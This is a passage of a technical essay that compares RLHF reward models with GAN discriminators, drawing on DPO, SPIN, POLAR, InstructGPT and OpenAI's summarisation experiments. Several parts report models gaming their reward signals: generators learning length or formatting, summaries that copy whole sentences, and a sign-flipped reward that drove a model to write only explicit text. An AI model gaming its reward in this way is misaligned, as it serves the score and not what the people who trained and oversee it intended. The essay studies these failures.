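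*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used preference scores throughout pretraining. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from random weights on 3.32 billion tokens, with three separate aims: to avoid offensive language, to avoid revealing personal information, and to follow a style guide for Python code. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of the training text. In the most successful method, conditional training, they put a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment and then trained the model with ordinary next-token prediction. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" marker.

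The average toxicity score of the model's outputs fell from 0.0141 under standard pretraining to 0.0011. The model was also slightly better than the standard one at predicting the last word of a passage, so it had not lost its language ability. Korbak and colleagues also tried adding the feedback later. The scores for personal information, where lower is again better, were 0.0013 with feedback throughout training, 0.0018 with feedback in the second half, and 0.0023 with feedback in only the last tenth.

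So feedback can start before the generator writes coherently. But this is weaker evidence about human preference than the paper's title suggests, because the scores came from a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal details and a code checker, and nobody compared two outputs. The late feedback was also not RLHF. Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because it did worse than their other methods. The model still learned to write through next-token prediction, and the markers only taught it to tell wanted text from unwanted text.

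Tan and colleagues combine judgements of existing text with judgements of the generator's outputs. Their method works through the pretraining documents in chunks of 128 tokens:

1. The generator reads a passage and writes one or more continuations.
2. A finished language model may also rewrite the document's real continuation to make it better or safer.
3. An AI judge scores the candidates, which can include the real continuation, the rewrite and the generator's own attempts.
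4. The generator trains on the best candidate, or on the contrast between the best and the worst.

Early in training, the judge mostly chose the original or rewritten text, but it chose the generator's own attempts more and more often as they improved. This shift followed from the judge's choices, not from a date the developers set.

They tried this on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, starting from random weights. An AI judge compared its continuations of ordinary text with those of an existing pretrained model of the same size. The new model won 1.3% of comparisons after standard next-token training for the same number of steps. It won 5.3% when the judge chose between real and rewritten text during training, and 32.4% when the judge chose between rewritten text and the generator's own attempt. For continuations of unsafe passages, the order of these two methods was reversed, with the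 first winning 25.8% and the second 12.1%. The generator's own attempts were therefore useful even when training started from random weights, but only when the judge could choose better text over them.

This also answers Gwern's question about where the improvement in any such scheme comes from. Here it comes from the finished model that acts as judge and rewriter, which was first trained on human text in the usual way.

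Two other methods check a model's output against existing text, so they don't need a rater to compare two samples. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) has the model reason about what comes next and rewards it for predicting the next token correctly. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues rewarded a model when an AI judge found its continuation close enough to the real one.

### Threshold or cost

Coherence affects both whether comparisons help and how much effort they take. When the judge scores the generator's own text, that text must reach a minimum level of coherence. Below it, good outputs are so rare that the generator learns whatever else earns reward, such as length or formatting. The minimum depends on the task and the judge. Tens of millions of words of training text were enough for simple stories, while school maths took billions of tokens and became reliable only at about 10 billion.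 The models and training texts also differed, so these figures don't measure how much harder maths is than stories, but they are evidence against a single level of coherence at which feedback starts to work.

The cost of judging comparisons determines how far above the threshold a generator should be before developers collect them. An automatic check can sort through thousands of failures, but paying people is worthwhile only when most pairs give them a real choice. None of these experiments had people rate a weak generator's output, so the threshold for human raters is inferred from the arithmetic. The word "once" in the claim is therefore sound advice for RLHF, where people compare a model's own outputs. It does not hold for preferences in general, because a judge that reads existing text can influence a generator before it has written a sentence.

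## Judging whether text is human and judging whether it is better

According to premise 3, a reward model replaces a discriminator once the generator writes coherently. The two models are trained in almost the same way, although a discriminator predicts who wrote a text and a reward model predicts which text raters would choose. Changing only the labels in the training data can turn one into the other.

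### Two classifiers with one loss

Raters supply choices, and a reward model has to supply numbers. The usual link between them is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. It assumes that every text x has a reward r(x), and that the chance of raters choosing text A over text B is:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

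The logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal rewards, raters choose each half the time. They choose A 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe fitting these rewards as a binary classification problem. For each pair, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

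loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

A reward model's loss on a pair is 0.31 if it scores the chosen text 1 point higher than the other text, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. Over many pairs, training moves the rewards towards values that predict how often raters choose each text. Only the gaps between rewards matter, so a reward of 2 means that raters tend to choose the answer over those with lower rewards, not that the answer is good.

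A discriminator has the same kind of loss. Let s(x) be its score before the logistic function turns it into a probability, so that D(x) = σ(s(x)). Since 1 − σ(z) equals σ(−z), the loss for one human text and one generated text is:

loss = −log σ(s(human)) − log σ(−s(generated))

Both judges are therefore logistic classifiers. The discriminator compares each text's score with a fixed threshold of zero, while the reward model compares the scores of two texts.

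That difference is small, as an experiment without raters would show. Suppose the developers pair each human text with a generated text and always label the human text as the winner. In the earlier three-sentence example, people wrote "It rained all day" 50% of the time and "The bus was late" 30% of the time, while the generator wrote them 80% and 20% of the time. The chance that the person wrote the bus sentence and the generator wrote the rain sentence is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the chance of the reverse is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The bus sentence therefore wins 71% of the pairs that contain both sentences, and a Bradley-Terry model fits this result by setting the bus sentence's reward 0.88 higher than the rain sentence's.

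The same calculation for any two texts gives the best possible reward:

r(x) = log(p(x) / q(x)) + a constant

Again, p(x) is the probability that a person writes x, and q(x) is the probability that the generator does. A perfect discriminator's score s(x) is also log(p(x) / q(x)), so a reward model trained only on such pairs, as Gwern suggested for the first stage, is a discriminator.

When raters choose the winners, the reward model can learn which text is better instead of which text is human, because both texts in a pair can come from the generator and a human text can lose. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers may want a model to recognize the misconception, but they don't want the model to repeat it in half of its answers on the subject.

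Suppose people state a misconception in half of their answers to a question and answer correctly in the other half, while the generator always answers correctly. The best discriminator scores the misconception 1 and the correct answer 0.33, because people write the correct answer less often than the generator does. If the generator ever sampled the misconception, training on that score would reward it. A rater who knows the facts would choose the correct answer every time.

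### The distribution that RLHF aims for

An ideal adversarial contest ends when the generator matches human text. To find where RLHF ends, let q₀(x) be the reference model's probability of writing x, and let β set the size of the KL penalty. For a given prompt, the generator trains to maximise this average over the texts it writes:

average of [ r(x) − β log(q(x) / q₀(x)) ]

Rafailov and colleagues derive the best possible generator as follows:

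1. Define a target distribution, t(x) = q₀(x) exp(r(x) / β) / Z. The constant Z is the sum of q₀(x) exp(r(x) / β) over all texts, which makes the target probabilities add up to 1.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange to get r(x) = β log(t(x) / q₀(x)) + β log Z.
3. Substitute this for r(x) in the average. The q₀ terms cancel, leaving β log Z minus β times the average of log(q(x) / t(x)).
4. That remaining average is the KL divergence of q from t. It can't be negative, and it is zero only when q equals t. Since Z doesn't depend on q, the generator does best when it matches t.

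The target of RLHF with a KL penalty is therefore the reference model's distribution, with each text's probability multiplied by exp(r / β) and the probabilities then rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a generator has already learned to write all three example sentences exactly as often as people do. A perfect discriminator outputs 1/2 for each of them, and adversarial training stops. Developers then make this generator the reference model and ask raters to compare the sentences. The raters find the weather dull and the violin more interesting, and the reward model learns rewards of 0, 1 and 2:

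| Sentence | People and reference model | Reward | Target at β = 1 | Target at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rained all day. | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| The bus was late. | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Her violin needs new strings. | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by them gives 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48, and dividing these by their sum, 2.79, gives the target. Halving β squares the multipliers, so the violin sentence makes up most of the generator's output. With no penalty, the generator would do best by writing only that sentence.

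The trained generator no longer matches human text, and a discriminator could detect the change. At β = 1, the best new discriminator would score the rain sentence 0.74 and the violin sentence 0.27. Training against it would restore the original proportions and reverse the effect of the raters' feedback. The discriminator and the raters push the generator in opposite directions here, whereas on the stronger reading of premise 3 they would push it towards the same kind of text.

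### An imaginary writer

The weaker reading of premise 3, that the two judges play the same role in the algorithm, is easier to defend. When the generator reaches its target, the reward model still scores the sentences 0, 1 and 2. Training stops because the KL penalty offsets these differences. At β = 1, the penalty is −1.03 for the rain sentence, −0.03 for the bus sentence and 0.97 for the violin sentence. A negative penalty is a bonus for writing something less often than the reference model does. Subtracting the penalties from the rewards leaves 1.03 for each sentence, so no change to the generator would raise its average score after the penalty.

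The same thing happens when a discriminator outputs 1/2 for every text, and the algebra explains why. Rearranging the definition of the target gives:

r(x) − β log(q(x) / q₀(x)) = β log(t(x) / q(x)) + a constant

The left side is the full training signal in RLHF, the reward minus the penalty. The right side is the score of a perfect discriminator, multiplied by β, with t in place of p. RLHF with a KL penalty is therefore equivalent to training against a perfect discriminator that compares the generator with an imaginary writer whose texts follow the target distribution. The part of the signal that depends on the generator updates automatically, because a language model can compute the probability of its own text.

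This supports premise 3 less than it may seem to, because the algebra works for any reward. A reward that simply counted semicolons would also define an imaginary writer, one who used a lot of them. The equivalence shows that RLHF can be described as an adversarial method, but whether the imaginary writer resembles a real one or writes well depends on the raters, the reward model and the reference model.

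An ordinary discriminator's best score depends on q, so a frozen one goes out of date whenever the generator changes. Raters' preferences do not depend on the generator in this way, so a perfect reward model would never need retraining. A real reward model, however, is accurate only for text similar to its training examples. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the KL penalty keeps the generator close to that text and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

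The target also shows how much RLHF depends on the earlier stages of training. Multiplying a probability of zero by any number gives zero, so a sentence that the reference model can't write never appears in the target. Suppose the reference model writes the violin sentence once in 10,000 attempts and divides the rest of its output between rain and buses about 80% to 20%. Although the violin sentence has the highest reward, its target probability at β = 1 is only about 0.055%. Lambert likewise concludes that effective RLHF needs a strong starting point and can't solve every problem alone.

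### Rewards inferred from examples

The earlier mathematical link between GANs and reward learning, in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, concerns a different source of rewards. Finn and colleagues start from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that an expert's behaviour becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises:

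p(x) = exp(r(x)) / Z

Finn and colleagues build a discriminator from this assumption. It learns only an estimate of p(x), and the generator supplies q(x). The best estimate of p(x) doesn't depend on the generator, so the learned part doesn't become outdated as the generator improves. They suggest that this independence could make training much more stable.

Their method trains the generator to get a high reward and to have high entropy, which means spreading its probability over many outputs. This is the RLHF objective with β = 1 and a reference model that gives every text the same probability. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* also discusses a related result by Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon, who derive the GAN objective from imitation learning by restricting the reward function in a particular way.

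They differ in how they learn the reward. In the three-sentence example, inverse reinforcement learning would infer rewards of −0.69 for rain, −1.20 for buses and −1.61 for the violin, up to a constant added to all three. These values are the logarithms of how often people write each sentence. The raters ranked the sentences in the opposite order, with the violin first and rain last.

Inferring a reward from frequency makes sense if the examples come from an expert trying to do something well, such as a person demonstrating a task to a robot. It makes less sense for ordinary web text, since what people write most often isn't what they most like to read. Demonstrations by skilled writers fall in between. People comparing texts can prefer a kind that is rarely written.

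### DPO and SPIN

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, removes the separate reward model. Step 2 of the derivation expresses a reward as the logarithm of a ratio between two language models. DPO replaces the target in that ratio with the generator itself and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry loss. Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels:

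loss = −log σ(β log(q(chosen) / q₀(chosen)) − β log(q(rejected) / q₀(rejected)))

The generator trains directly on this loss using a fixed set of comparisons, and doesn't need to generate text during training. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, with a larger change when the model ranks them in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

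In the three-sentence example, a generator that has reached the β = 1 target has implicit rewards of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These have the same gaps as the reward model's scores of 0, 1 and 2, so the generator contains the reward model's information. DPO thus aims for the same distribution as RLHF with a KL penalty, but it has no separate judge and doesn't train two networks against each other. Describing preference training as a GAN requires treating the generator as its own discriminator.

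Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) takes that idea literally. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, start with a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The method repeats these steps:

1. The current model answers the prompts in its fine-tuning data.
2. Each of its answers goes into a pair with the reference answer from the data, which always counts as the winner.
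3. A copy of the model trains on the pairs, with a loss of the same form as DPO's and the current model as the reference model.
4. The trained copy becomes the current model.

Because the reference answer always wins, the labels are a discriminator's. Chen and colleagues compare SPIN to a GAN in which both players are versions of one language model. They also prove that if each round of training finds the best solution, the next model's distribution is proportional to:

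q(x) × (p(x) / q(x))^(1/λ)

Here p is the distribution of the reference answers, and λ has the same role as β. This is the RLHF target again, where the reward is log(p(x) / q(x)), a perfect discriminator's score. If people write the three sentences 50%, 30% and 20% of the time and the current model writes them 80%, 10% and 10%, one round at λ = 2 changes the model's proportions to 67%, 18% and 15%. At λ = 1, the model would match people's proportions in one round. The proof assumes that the language model can represent the required distribution.

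Under similar assumptions, training stops only when the model matches the reference answers. Chen and colleagues recognise that this limits how good the model can get. Comparing a model's own answers with each other doesn't impose the same limit, because the better answer may also be better than anything in the reference data.

Using 50,000 prompts, SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points and the second added 1.32, and later gains shrank towards zero, as the theory predicts. More supervised fine-tuning on the original data added less than 1 point. After one round, SPIN did about as well as DPO with some 62,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4, and after two it did better.

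In one example from the SPIN paper, the original model was asked how commuters in Southampton travel and gave exact percentages, which it had probably invented. The reference answer included a warning about having no current data, then listed buses as the most popular choice. After one round of SPIN, the model gave a similar warning and described the city's transport without percentages. In this case, becoming more like the reference answer also made the model's answer better.

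But the reference answers came from UltraChat, a set of conversations that its developers generated with OpenAI's models, so people did not write them. The experiment therefore shows that a model can improve by learning to resemble a stronger model's answers, and some of the gain may be only imitation. It still counts against premise 2, because it shows that a discriminator's labels can improve a fluent generator, but it can't show that telling human text from machine text is the same as judging quality.

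A smaller experiment shows that a generator trained against a discriminator can learn what an answer should look like without learning to answer correctly. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced both the raters and the reward model with a discriminator that they retrained alongside the generator. In one test, they trained a small GPT-2 model against a discriminator that had seen the short answers in a question-answering dataset. The generator learned to write shorter answers, but their meaning was worse than that of the original model's answers.

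Zhang and colleagues also asked a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, and 8 of the 10 samples they show were positive. They attribute this to the discriminator, but its genuine examples included negative reviews too, so it is unclear why the discriminator would favour positive ones. The samples also don't show how often the generator wrote positive reviews beforehand. Developers who want a discriminator to reward positive reviews have to give it only positive reviews as genuine examples, so that their preference enters through the choice of examples instead of through ratings.

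### Judges trained to tell models apart

POLAR, a family of reward models from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University, uses the two kinds of training in sequence. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that a reward model is a "policy discriminator", which judges how far one generator's behaviour is from another's. They start from the formula that expresses a reward as the logarithm of a ratio between the target and the initial model. They also object to training a judge on one standard of quality from the start, because a standard often has an opposite that reverses the ranking.

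One judge reads a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer. During the judge's pretraining, one language model writes two continuations of a passage, and another model writes a third. A Bradley-Terry loss trains the judge to score the two continuations from the same model as a better match than two from different models. The training data contained 3.6 trillion tokens from 184 models, 78 of which were copies of a single model saved at different points in its training.

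This stage needs no raters. Language models wrote all the continuations, so it doesn't teach the judge to recognise human writing either. Training then uses human rankings of three answers, from best to worst, for each of 150,000 examples. The best answer serves as the reference, and the judge learns to score the second-best as closer to it than the worst is.

Dou and colleagues tested how well their POLAR judges predicted human rankings. The 7-billion-parameter version was right 81.0% of the time on science and technical questions, compared with 54.8% for the best existing reward model tested. For creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. The task suited POLAR because the judge received the top-ranked answer and only had to choose between the other two. The researchers tried the existing models both with and without that answer and reported the better result, but those models had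 not been trained to use a reference answer.

The contribution of each part is clearer from a second test, in which different judges trained the same 8-billion-parameter chat model. These are its average scores on 20 benchmarks:

| Judge used in training (7 billion parameters) | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.49 |
| Ordinary reward model, trained on the same human rankings | 59.73 |
| The same, with reference answers | 60.76 |
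| The same, with reference answers and POLAR pretraining | 63.18 |

The ordinary reward model accounts for 3.24 points of the gain, the reference answers for 1.03 and the pretraining for 2.42. Learning to tell models apart therefore helped the judge learn what people prefer, even though the two tasks have different labels. With a smaller judge of 1.8 billion parameters, the pretraining added 3.15 points, more than the other two combined. Supervised fine-tuning on the same reference answers, with no judge, left the chat model's score almost unchanged at 56.44.

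POLAR is good evidence that the two skills overlap, but weaker evidence that a discriminator can replace raters, because the finished judge learned from 150,000 human rankings and needs a good reference answer for every prompt. A judge that rewards resemblance to the reference would presumably reward a poor answer if the reference were poor.

*Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang et al., 2026) adds discriminators to direct preference optimization (DPO) and keeps their judgments separate from the raters'. The discriminators compare the internal representations (the numbers in a model's final layer) that the generator and the reference model produce for the same answers, rather than the text itself. The generator learns to match the raters' choices while keeping its representations hard to tell from the reference model's.

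Jiang and colleagues report consistent improvements over DPO and similar methods on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chat answers. In their design, the discriminator acts like a KL penalty by limiting how far the generator drifts, while human preference determines the direction. If the discriminator also served as a preference signal, it would add little to the human preference data.

### Readers as detectors and as raters

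The two judgements may differ in mathematical theory, but only evidence from readers can show whether they differ in practice. Rafailov and colleagues provide an indirect test. They trained models on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. At the best setting, GPT-4 chose the DPO model's summary about 61% of the time, whereas a discriminator would have had to choose the human summary every time to be correct.

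GPT-4 made these judgments in place of human readers. When Rafailov and colleagues checked it on pairs of machine summaries, it agreed with people in 67% to 70% of close cases, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%). The preference for machine text also depended on the task. When the same model summarised news articles, which it had not been trained on, GPT-4 chose the model's summary over the human one only 36% of the time.

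Studies of how well people detect machine text have reached very different results depending on who the readers were. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked untrained readers whether a person or a machine had written stories, news articles and recipes. With text from GPT-3, the readers did no better than chance, and brief training with instructions or examples raised their accuracy to 55% at most. They would have been useless as discriminators, but a reader who can't tell who wrote two recipes may still have a clear opinion about which is easier to follow.

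Their results come from untrained readers and the models of that time. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, had people classify 300 non-fiction articles, some written by newer models. A majority vote of five frequent users misclassified only one article, even though some of the machine text had been paraphrased or altered to seem more human. These readers noticed words that language models overuse, but they also judged formality, originality and clarity. An overused word may do a text little harm, but a rater might also mark down a lack of originality or clarity. Some clues to a text's origin are therefore also reasons to like or dislike it.

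*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) examined both whether machine text could be detected and whether readers preferred it to human text. Trained writers and language models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and readers compared them without knowing which was which. When the models were given only instructions and examples in a prompt, readers with postgraduate training in writing strongly preferred the human passages. Ordinary readers did not consistently prefer them, even though an automatic detector flagged 97% of the machine passages as machine-written.

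The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works. The detector flagged only 3% of the new machine passages, and both groups of readers tended to prefer them to the human ones. This was partly because fine-tuning had removed clichés and other habits that made the text detectable and that expert readers disliked. Up to that point, making the text harder to detect and making it better went together, as the stronger reading of premise 3 would predict. But readers still tended to prefer the machine's passages when the detector could seldom tell them from human ones. A discriminator that uses human writing as its standard could train a generator to surpass that writing only by accident.

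## What happened when human comparisons became the training signal

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI applied to a language model a method that had trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs on people's choices. Over the next three years they extended it from single sentences to summaries and then to a general assistant. In all of these experiments, the generator could already write, and human comparisons replaced next-token prediction, demonstrations or an automatic score as its training signal. No discriminator had trained it, although these are the experiments in which human preference should have replaced one if the claim is right.

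### Five thousand choices for style

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For their simplest tasks, they gave the model a short passage from a book and had it continue the text for about one sentence. Raters saw four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one or, in a second task, the most "vividly descriptive". The researchers trained a reward model on 5,000 of these choices, then trained the generator on the reward model's scores with a KL penalty.

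Raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original GPT-2's in 88% of comparisons for positive sentiment and 86% for description. More data hardly helped, as models trained on 20,000 choices won only 52% and 53% of comparisons with models trained on 5,000.

Earlier researchers had used reinforcement learning on text, but with common automatic scores such as BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries, which count the words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. To compare human choices with an automatic judge, Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise positive Amazon reviews and used its score as the reward for another copy of the generator. Raters preferred the model trained on human choices in 77% of cases. The classifier had learned from product reviews but the raters were judging fiction, so part of the advantage may come from having labels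 for the right kind of text.

The raters judged only style, and Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an accident that shows how separate these two jobs were. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed natural. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so these now received high rewards, and the generator soon wrote nothing else.

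### Summaries that copied

Summarising was harder. Ziegler and colleagues collected up to 60,000 choices for each of two tasks, one with news articles and the other with Reddit posts whose authors had added their own summaries. They compared training on these choices with supervised fine-tuning on the human-written reference summaries, and also tried one after the other. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model for accuracy:

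| Training | News: sentences copied | News: accurate summaries | Reddit: sentences copied | Reddit: accurate summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 8% | 6 of 30 | 4% | 6 of 30 |
| Reference summaries | 16% | 19 of 30 | 3% | 8 of 30 |
| Human choices | 98% | 29 of 30 | 71% | 26 of 30 |
| Reference summaries, then human choices | 30% | 20 of 30 | 6% | 11 of 30 |

The model trained only on human choices had learned to copy whole sentences, skipping greetings and other uninformative openings. Copying also kept its output accurate, while the models that paraphrased often made false statements by swapping names or joining sentences incorrectly.

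Raters preferred the copied summaries to those of the model trained on reference summaries 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 80% of the time for news. They also preferred them to the reference summaries, 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. But they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to the copied summaries, choosing those sentences in 55% of comparisons for Reddit and 60% for news.

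Unlike their raters, the researchers thought the reference summaries captured the overall message better. OpenAI had told the raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not told them to penalise copying, and it suspected that they worked faster by choosing whichever summary copied. When choosing among four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the hired raters 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

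The ROUGE scores ranked the two models in the opposite order from the raters. The model trained on reference summaries averaged 31.1 on news, against 28.7 for the model trained on human choices. Replacing the reference texts with raters had therefore changed the standard of quality, and the researchers thought the new standard was not the one they wanted.

### Gwern's folk tunes

OpenAI released its code, and Gwern used it for the folk-tune experiment that led to the comparison with GANs. The generator was the smallest GPT-2, already trained on tunes in ABC notation, a text format for music. Gwern wanted to use human choices to correct the repetition and aimlessness left by next-token prediction. In each round, Gwern picked the better tune from each of many pairs, retrained both models and sampled new tunes to rate. Twenty-three rounds produced about 7,400 ratings.

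In a blind test, tunes from the tuned model beat the original model's in 93 of 210 comparisons (44%). If the models were equally good, a result at least that far from half would occur about one time in ten, so the test is weak evidence that the training did harm and no evidence that it helped. Gwern thought the tunes had become less repetitive, but that cleaner data or a larger model might have reduced repetition as much.

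One early obstacle was a rule in OpenAI's code that gave −1 to any sample without a full stop in the expected place. Tunes in ABC notation rarely contain full stops, so every tune got the same score and the generator had nothing to learn from. A discriminator that rejects every sample from an untrained generator causes the same problem.

Removing the rule did not produce a clear success. In *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, Gwern mainly blames too few ratings, since summarisation had required up to 60,000, and notes that the generator could easily exploit the reward model. After OpenAI had better results with larger models, Gwern suggested that larger reward models learn more from each rating, and that the small one had never learned such subtle preferences. Disagreement between raters was an unlikely cause, because Gwern was rating by personal preference.

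### Summaries preferred to the references

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit posts with larger models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Before using any comparisons, they fine-tuned each model on reference summaries, a step that had greatly reduced copying in the earlier experiment. They supervised their raters much more closely, with paid training, detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Raters wrote down what the two summaries seemed to mean before reading the post and comparing them, which exposed ambiguities. On a test set of pairs, raters now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

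The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only on reference summaries. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries even more often, though these were longer than the references. After an adjustment for length, raters still preferred them about 65% of the time. They gave 45% of this model's summaries the top mark for overall quality, compared with 23% of the references.

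The training also carried over to news articles, which the model had not been trained to summarise. Its summaries were almost as good as those of a model of the same size trained on news summaries, and much shorter.

Training on comparisons had therefore beaten training on demonstrations, but collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time, and Stiennon and colleagues could not spend as many hours on new, high-quality demonstrations. Their results do not show whether an hour spent comparing summaries improves a model more than an hour spent writing them.

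Stiennon and colleagues also measured how well other judges predicted the raters' choices. When both summaries came from a model trained only on references, ROUGE picked the raters' favourite about 57% of the time. When both came from a model trained on comparisons, ROUGE did no better than chance, and neither did the probability that the supervised model gave each summary, while the reward models were right 62% of the time. This is good evidence for part of the claim, that likelihood and overlap with human text stopped being useful guides to quality while a judge trained on human choices still worked. It is less clear that a discriminator would have failed too, because they did not report testing one.

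Their reward model had learned more than surface features. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, making it false, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But the reward model was also biased toward longer summaries. When raters improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

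### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from one task to the range of tasks OpenAI's customers requested. They started from GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked the models' outputs for 33,000 prompts. Each ranking covered four to nine outputs and so gave 6 to 36 pairs, which puts the total between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, so they contain less information than the same number of separate judgements.

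InstructGPT became well known because raters preferred the outputs of its smallest model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. On tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

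Part of this improvement came from demonstrations, which were used before the comparisons. The model trained only on demonstrations already beat GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. Training on comparisons produced a further gain, and InstructGPT won about 73% of the time against the largest model trained only on demonstrations. GPT-3 also had a disadvantage, because its pretraining had taught it to continue web pages and the test consisted of requests. The small model's win shows that it was better at answering requests, not that 33,000 rankings had given it the knowledge of a model a hundred times larger.

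Raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To check whether the model had merely learned its own raters' preferences, Ouyang and colleagues hired new raters who had supplied none of the training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. In another test, reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. The new raters came from the same suppliers, so this check is weak evidence of what the wider public prefers.

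Training on preferences also lowered the model's scores on reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these losses by mixing next-token prediction on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. InstructGPT then scored above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, though it still lagged on SQuAD, DROP and translation, and raters liked its answers as much as before. A stronger KL penalty worked less well because it lowered the reward significantly and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP.

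So even the best-known success of RLHF did not rely on human comparisons alone. They became the main signal for answering requests, but the model also needed next-token prediction to keep some of its other abilities. The preference stage was also small, with reinforcement learning for the largest model using 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

### Two ideas in one method

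Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger on language models, argued that OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries combined two almost unrelated ideas. The first was to collect people's preferences and train a model to predict them, which is ordinary supervised learning with an unusual kind of label. The second was to train a generator on a score for the whole text instead of on each next token, which is reinforcement learning and works with any score. The reward model connects the two, so a good result from the combination does not show which idea was responsible.

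nostalgebraist doubted that reinforcement learning was necessary. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had learned to write very well without it, and many faults sit in one place. If a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada", a rater could mark the last word, and the generator could learn directly to make that word less likely. The usual method instead turns the objection into a verdict on the whole passage and leaves the generator to work out by trial and error which word caused it. Marking words would be harder for other faults, such as a summary that leaves out the main point, because no single word is wrong.

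Human comparisons and reinforcement learning can be used separately. The earlier work on ROUGE had applied reinforcement learning to an automatic metric instead of human comparisons, and direct preference optimization later trained on comparisons without reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling doesn't train the generator. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

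To measure what human preferences contribute, an experiment has to keep the optimisation method the same and change the judge. Ziegler and colleagues compared human preferences with a sentiment classifier. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n sampling to choose summaries, either by ROUGE or by reward models trained on human comparisons. As n increased, the summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner, and at a much lower quality, than those chosen by the reward models. Human comparisons were the better signal in both experiments, but the automatic judges they were tested against were much cruder than a trained discriminator.

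nostalgebraist also pointed out that OpenAI used the same raters to provide the training labels and to evaluate the summaries. A model trained on some people's choices should please those people more than a model that was not, and only a serious mistake could have produced the opposite result. The additional raters for InstructGPT partly answer this objection.

### When the score rises and quality falls

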